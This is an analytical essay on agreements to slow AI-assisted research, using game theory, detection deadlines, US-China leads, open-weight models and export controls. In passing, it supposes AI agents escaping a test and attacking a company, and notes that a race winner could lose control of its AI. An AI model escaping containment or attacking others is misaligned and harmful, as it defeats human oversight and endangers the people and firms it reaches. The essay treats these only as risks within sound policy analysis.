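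Selective sharing is hardest when the same technique improves both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into commercial products. If its inventors had kept it secret, competitors would have progressed more slowly, but other safety researchers could not have studied or improved it. A developer deciding whether to publish such a technique today would face the same tradeoff, and its commercial interest would favor secrecy. Outside evaluators with access to the technique could judge whether the developer has a good reason to withhold it.

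## Conditions under which an agreement holds

A company that has agreed to limit its use of AI in research can still compare the gains from keeping the agreement with those it could get by breaking it. Inspections and security affect that comparison, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show by how much.

### Two companies and two games

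Suppose companies A and B must each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows A's monthly payoff in made-up units. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Symbol | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races while B restrains itself | T | 5 | 3 |
| Both restrain themselves | R | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | P | 1 | 1 |
| A restrains itself while B races | S | 0 | 0 |

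In a prisoner's dilemma, company A does better by racing whatever company B does. If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each company would still gain by breaking its promise.

In an assurance game, A prefers restraint if B also holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and races only if it fears that B will race. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's average payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) from racing. A therefore chooses restraint if p is at least one half, so companies in this position mainly need good evidence about what the others will do.

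*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* both describe developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. But Martin explains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, which fits an assurance game at least as well. The companies' statements cannot show which game they are in, because a company that planned to cheat would also call for joint restraint.

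Whether an agreement holds depends partly on how dangerous the companies think racing is. Suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 to a company if all goes well, but has a probability d of causing a catastrophe worth −20. If joint restraint is safe and worth 3, racing is the better choice only when 5(1 − d) − 20d > 3, or when d is below 8 percent. An executive who puts the risk at 2 percent would race even if the rival held back (a prisoner's dilemma), while one who puts it at 15 percent would hold back if the rival did too (an assurance game).

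Financial markets make racing more attractive. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after Amodei's first pacing essay, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Executives who fear a catastrophe still have to answer to investors who would lose money from a slowdown.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust one another to cooperate, gain a lot from joint cooperation, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by exploiting others, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates. The conditions correspond to p and the four payoffs in the table. They also help explain why Anthropic was willing to adopt a 14-day waiting period alone but not a longer one, since it would lose little by waiting two weeks even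 if its rivals did not.

### How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies may keep an agreement if they face the same choice every month and a violation would end the agreement. Suppose a company that cheats gets T each month for k months, until inspectors discover the violation. The agreement then breaks down, and every company gets P each month afterward. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff next month. It is below one because companies value present payoffs more than future ones and because the contest might end.

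A company that always keeps the agreement gets a total of

R + δR + δ²R + ... = R / (1 − δ)

A company that cheats gets T for k months and P afterward, for a total of

T(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + δ^k P / (1 − δ)

Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, then δ^6 is about 0.53 and δ^7 about 0.48, so inspectors have to discover cheating within six months. If companies care less about the future, so that δ is 0.7, inspectors have one month.

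Inspectors can also deter cheating without a fixed deadline for detection. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.9, an 11 percent chance of catching the cheat each month is just enough. Detection would then take nine months on average, but the chance of catching the cheat early, when the loss matters most, makes up for the longer wait.

Leaks also change the deadline for discovering cheating. If restrained companies' insights leak to developers outside the agreement, and the stronger competition reduces the value of joint restraint (R) from 3 to 2, the deadline falls from six months to two. But if a cheat's discoveries leak to its rivals, its advantage shrinks. Reducing the payoff from cheating (T) from 5 to 4 while R stays at 3 extends the deadline to ten months.

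### When a short lead decides the contest

The six-month deadline works only if the other companies can still punish a cheater after six months. Suppose that any company that gets three months ahead wins permanently, because its AI then improves too fast for anyone to catch up. A company that cheats and wins before inspectors notice gets 5 every month and never faces the breakdown payoff of 1. It would get only 3 a month by keeping the agreement, so no value of δ makes keeping it worthwhile.

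The faster AI improves AI, the sooner this could happen. If breaking the limit made a company's research three times as fast as its rivals', it would gain two months on them every month and build a three-month lead in six weeks. Quarterly inspection reports would come too late. A limit on AI-assisted research is therefore easiest to enforce before AI speeds up research much, although the limit gains less time at that stage.

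*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a contest with a single winner. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down but makes disaster less likely if that team wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

If all teams know one another's skill, the leading team chooses a safety level of

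s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ (delta) is its lead in skill. A higher level would tempt the next team to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger. Better information about every team's abilities can also raise it, because teams that know the race is close take more risks. Evaluators therefore have a reason not to publish exact comparisons of unreleased AI systems. But the model does not include an agreement, so it gives no reason to keep compliance with one secret.

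### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, whatever its competitors did. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

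The old pledge committed Anthropic to restraint even if everyone else raced, which gives the lowest payoff in both games. The new condition limits that loss, but it also makes the company least likely to pause when competition is closest and everyone has the most reason to cut corners.

The change also shows that a company's own policy can do little to reassure its rivals. Anthropic could withdraw the pledge without anyone's consent, and the main penalty was criticism. Its 14-day wait has the same weakness. A law would be more dependable because a company could not cancel it when competition intensified.

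### How much time a lead buys

Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Chinese developers seem to be further behind. ChinaTalk starts with their average lag of about seven months and adds two for unreleased American models, although the two months are the writer's own estimate.

Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of its best Chinese rival. If leaked insights save the rival three months of work, the lead falls to six months. The company could then pause for six months before the rival caught up, or for four months if it wanted to resume with a two-month lead.

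Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the delay over a longer period without increasing it. At half speed, the company would use up its six-month lead in a year. It would make six months of progress in that year, so it would end up only six months behind where it would otherwise have been.

An agreement among American companies lets each of them wait longer than it could alone. If the leader is three months ahead of its closest American competitor, it can wait only three months by itself before the competitor catches up. If the competitor waits too, the main constraint is the leader's lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's rule that slowing down in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes." But the competitor in this example would be only six months ahead of China before the leaks and three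 months afterward, so it would want to resume sooner than the leader.

Six months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A slowdown would gain more time if Chinese progress depended on copying American progress. ChinaTalk compares such copying to drafting, in which a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A follower can distill the leader's models, use methods that the leader has already proved, and buy training data after the price has fallen.

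Suppose a share c of the rival's progress comes from copying, and this part slows in proportion when the leader slows. A leader that uses up a lead of L months then delays its own progress by

L / (1 − c)

months. With a six-month lead and c = 0.5, the delay is a year. At half speed the leader could spread it over two years, because the rival would slow to three-quarters of its former speed. If the rival copied nothing, the delay would be only six months.

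Nobody has measured c, the share of monthly progress that depends on copying. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that top American developers have about 16 times the compute of Chinese ones. That should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. This reduction suggests that copying matters a great deal, but it is not enough to calculate c.

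Better security would protect the leader's existing lead and stop the rival from copying new progress. If half of the rival's progress came from copying and security stopped all the copying, the leader could work at half speed without losing any of its lead. Security is unlikely to stop all copying, however. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

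A lead also gives inspectors more time to discover a violation, but a stricter limit leaves them less. Suppose members of an international agreement work at half speed and are six months ahead of a country that secretly breaks it. The violator, working at full speed, gains half a month on them every month. If inspectors need six months to discover the violation and the members need two more to return to full speed, the violator gains four months and is still two months behind. If the members had stopped completely, it would have gained eight months and taken the lead.

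### Can the United States slow down without China?

Amodei thinks the United States can regulate AI on its own, within the limits of its lead over China, and wants to make that lead as large as possible. His September essay backs restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. ChinaTalk also says the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate.

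Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) bases a similar conclusion on the American advantage in chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If both companies had equally capable models, he thinks the American company's research would be about 1.9 times as fast. The company could therefore match its counterpart's pace with about 29 percent of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

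The size of the compute advantage depends on what is counted, since the Federal Reserve figures cited earlier imply a national ratio of about five to one, while the 16-to-1 estimate covers only the top developers. The advantage also matters less if rivals can steal or copy the results. Parrack calls a lead that others could take overnight "functionally illusory" and wants to use the time gained from a slowdown to protect American companies against spies.

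Parrack also argues that a slower pace might not delay development at all, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. This is a good argument for working more carefully, but a weaker one for a fixed waiting period, which would delay every new model whether or not haste was causing problems.

The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown would be far too short, since the American lead is much shorter than the many years Lifland wants for safety research. He wants an early pause partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

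The formula supports this argument if alignment takes years. A six-month lead would become a five-year delay only if 90 percent of China's progress came from copying. If one extra year is enough, as Amodei suggests, a protected lead might be sufficient.

Opponents of a slowdown, including Trump, think even a short delay is dangerous. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts." If the first country to build very powerful AI could keep control of it and use it to dominate everyone else, even a small chance of losing the race would be a serious objection to slowing down. But the winner could lose control of its AI, and racing makes that more likely.

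Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. She also thinks many arguments that China is catching up confuse its ambitions or resources with useful abilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

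A government could avoid this problem by deciding in advance how large a lead would permit a slowdown, how to measure it, and when developers could speed up again. Otherwise officials could keep raising the required lead. They might also try to reach that lead by using AI to speed up AI research, which the agreement should limit.

### Developers who publish their weights

80,000 Hours notes that most leading Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back or make users wait before using the model for AI research.

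Open-weight models limit how long a waiting period can usefully be. Suppose an agreement kept each new model out of research for nine months, as AI Futures once proposed. If open-weight models were about four months behind, anyone could download a similar model long before the wait ended. If the agreement covered only a company's own models, the company could even switch its researchers to the downloaded one. The agreement should therefore cover every model above a given capability, whoever made it. Even then, outsiders could use the open model while members waited. A 60-day wait would cause less trouble because it would end before the open models caught up.

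Published weights, like stolen insights, matter most when they reach companies that already have large data centers, because a small group could not run as many research agents as a frontier developer.

An agreement could commit developers to keeping their most capable weights private, but that would be a sacrifice for developers that now publish them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, and free models help them win users around the world. The Chinese government could order these companies to stop publishing weights, but American companies have no such power, and an agreement among American companies to exclude open-weight rivals would raise antitrust problems.

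### Export controls

Export controls can preserve an American lead by limiting the chips available to Chinese developers. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and partly credited American and allied controls. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient in developing frontier models and argues for protecting the American advantage. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors.

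In September the controls still had large gaps. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and that the administration had held back from tougher action against smuggling there. Trump was also willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, although Beijing had avoided them to develop its own industry. Stricter controls could lead China to restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

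According to thezvi, Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The MATCH Act would stop China from buying most of the older chipmaking machines it can still get from abroad. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Congress will soon decide whether to attach it to the annual defense bill. Chinese manufacturers already use such machines to make AI chips, but only about 40 percent of the chips work, compared with the usual 80 percent. A ban would make it harder for them to expand. It would also reduce the supply of ordinary chips for cars and electronics and push China to develop its own machines faster.

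New controls may arrive too late to support a slowdown that begins now. The MATCH Act would give American allies eight months to comply. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of revealing whether someone had diverted them, but would allow up to a year for this, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also objects that the bill provides for periodic inspections rather than surprise visits, so smugglers could move chips before the inspectors arrived. A company that slowed down now could use up a six-month lead before either law had much effect.

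Existing controls may already be working better. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that stronger enforcement of chip and distillation controls slowed Chinese progress within weeks. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because models released now reflect research and chip purchases from months ago.

Controls can also make an international agreement harder to reach. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers," as Alberto reports. Chinese leaders have little reason to join a slowdown if they expect it to keep their country permanently behind. They may still accept one in return for easier access to chips if they expect controls to leave them behind anyway.

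### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." Amodei, who wants coordination with China alongside export controls, welcomed the incident channel.

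A channel for the American and Chinese governments to discuss AI incidents could make a later agreement more stable. If Chinese AI agents escaped from a test and attacked an American company, Beijing could explain what had happened before Washington concluded that China had broken the agreement. But the channel doesn't limit research or let either government inspect the other's data centers, so the agreement would still need another way to detect violations.

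Daniel Remler, who took part in the first American-Chinese AI dialogue two years ago, told NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against other issues, from rare earths to the war in Iran. This could delay an agreement but also gives each side more to offer. The United States could allow China to use more advanced chips if they stayed in data centers that both countries could inspect. But the chips would shorten the American lead, leaving Washington less time to respond if the inspections failed, so it would need enough confidence in the inspections to accept that risk.
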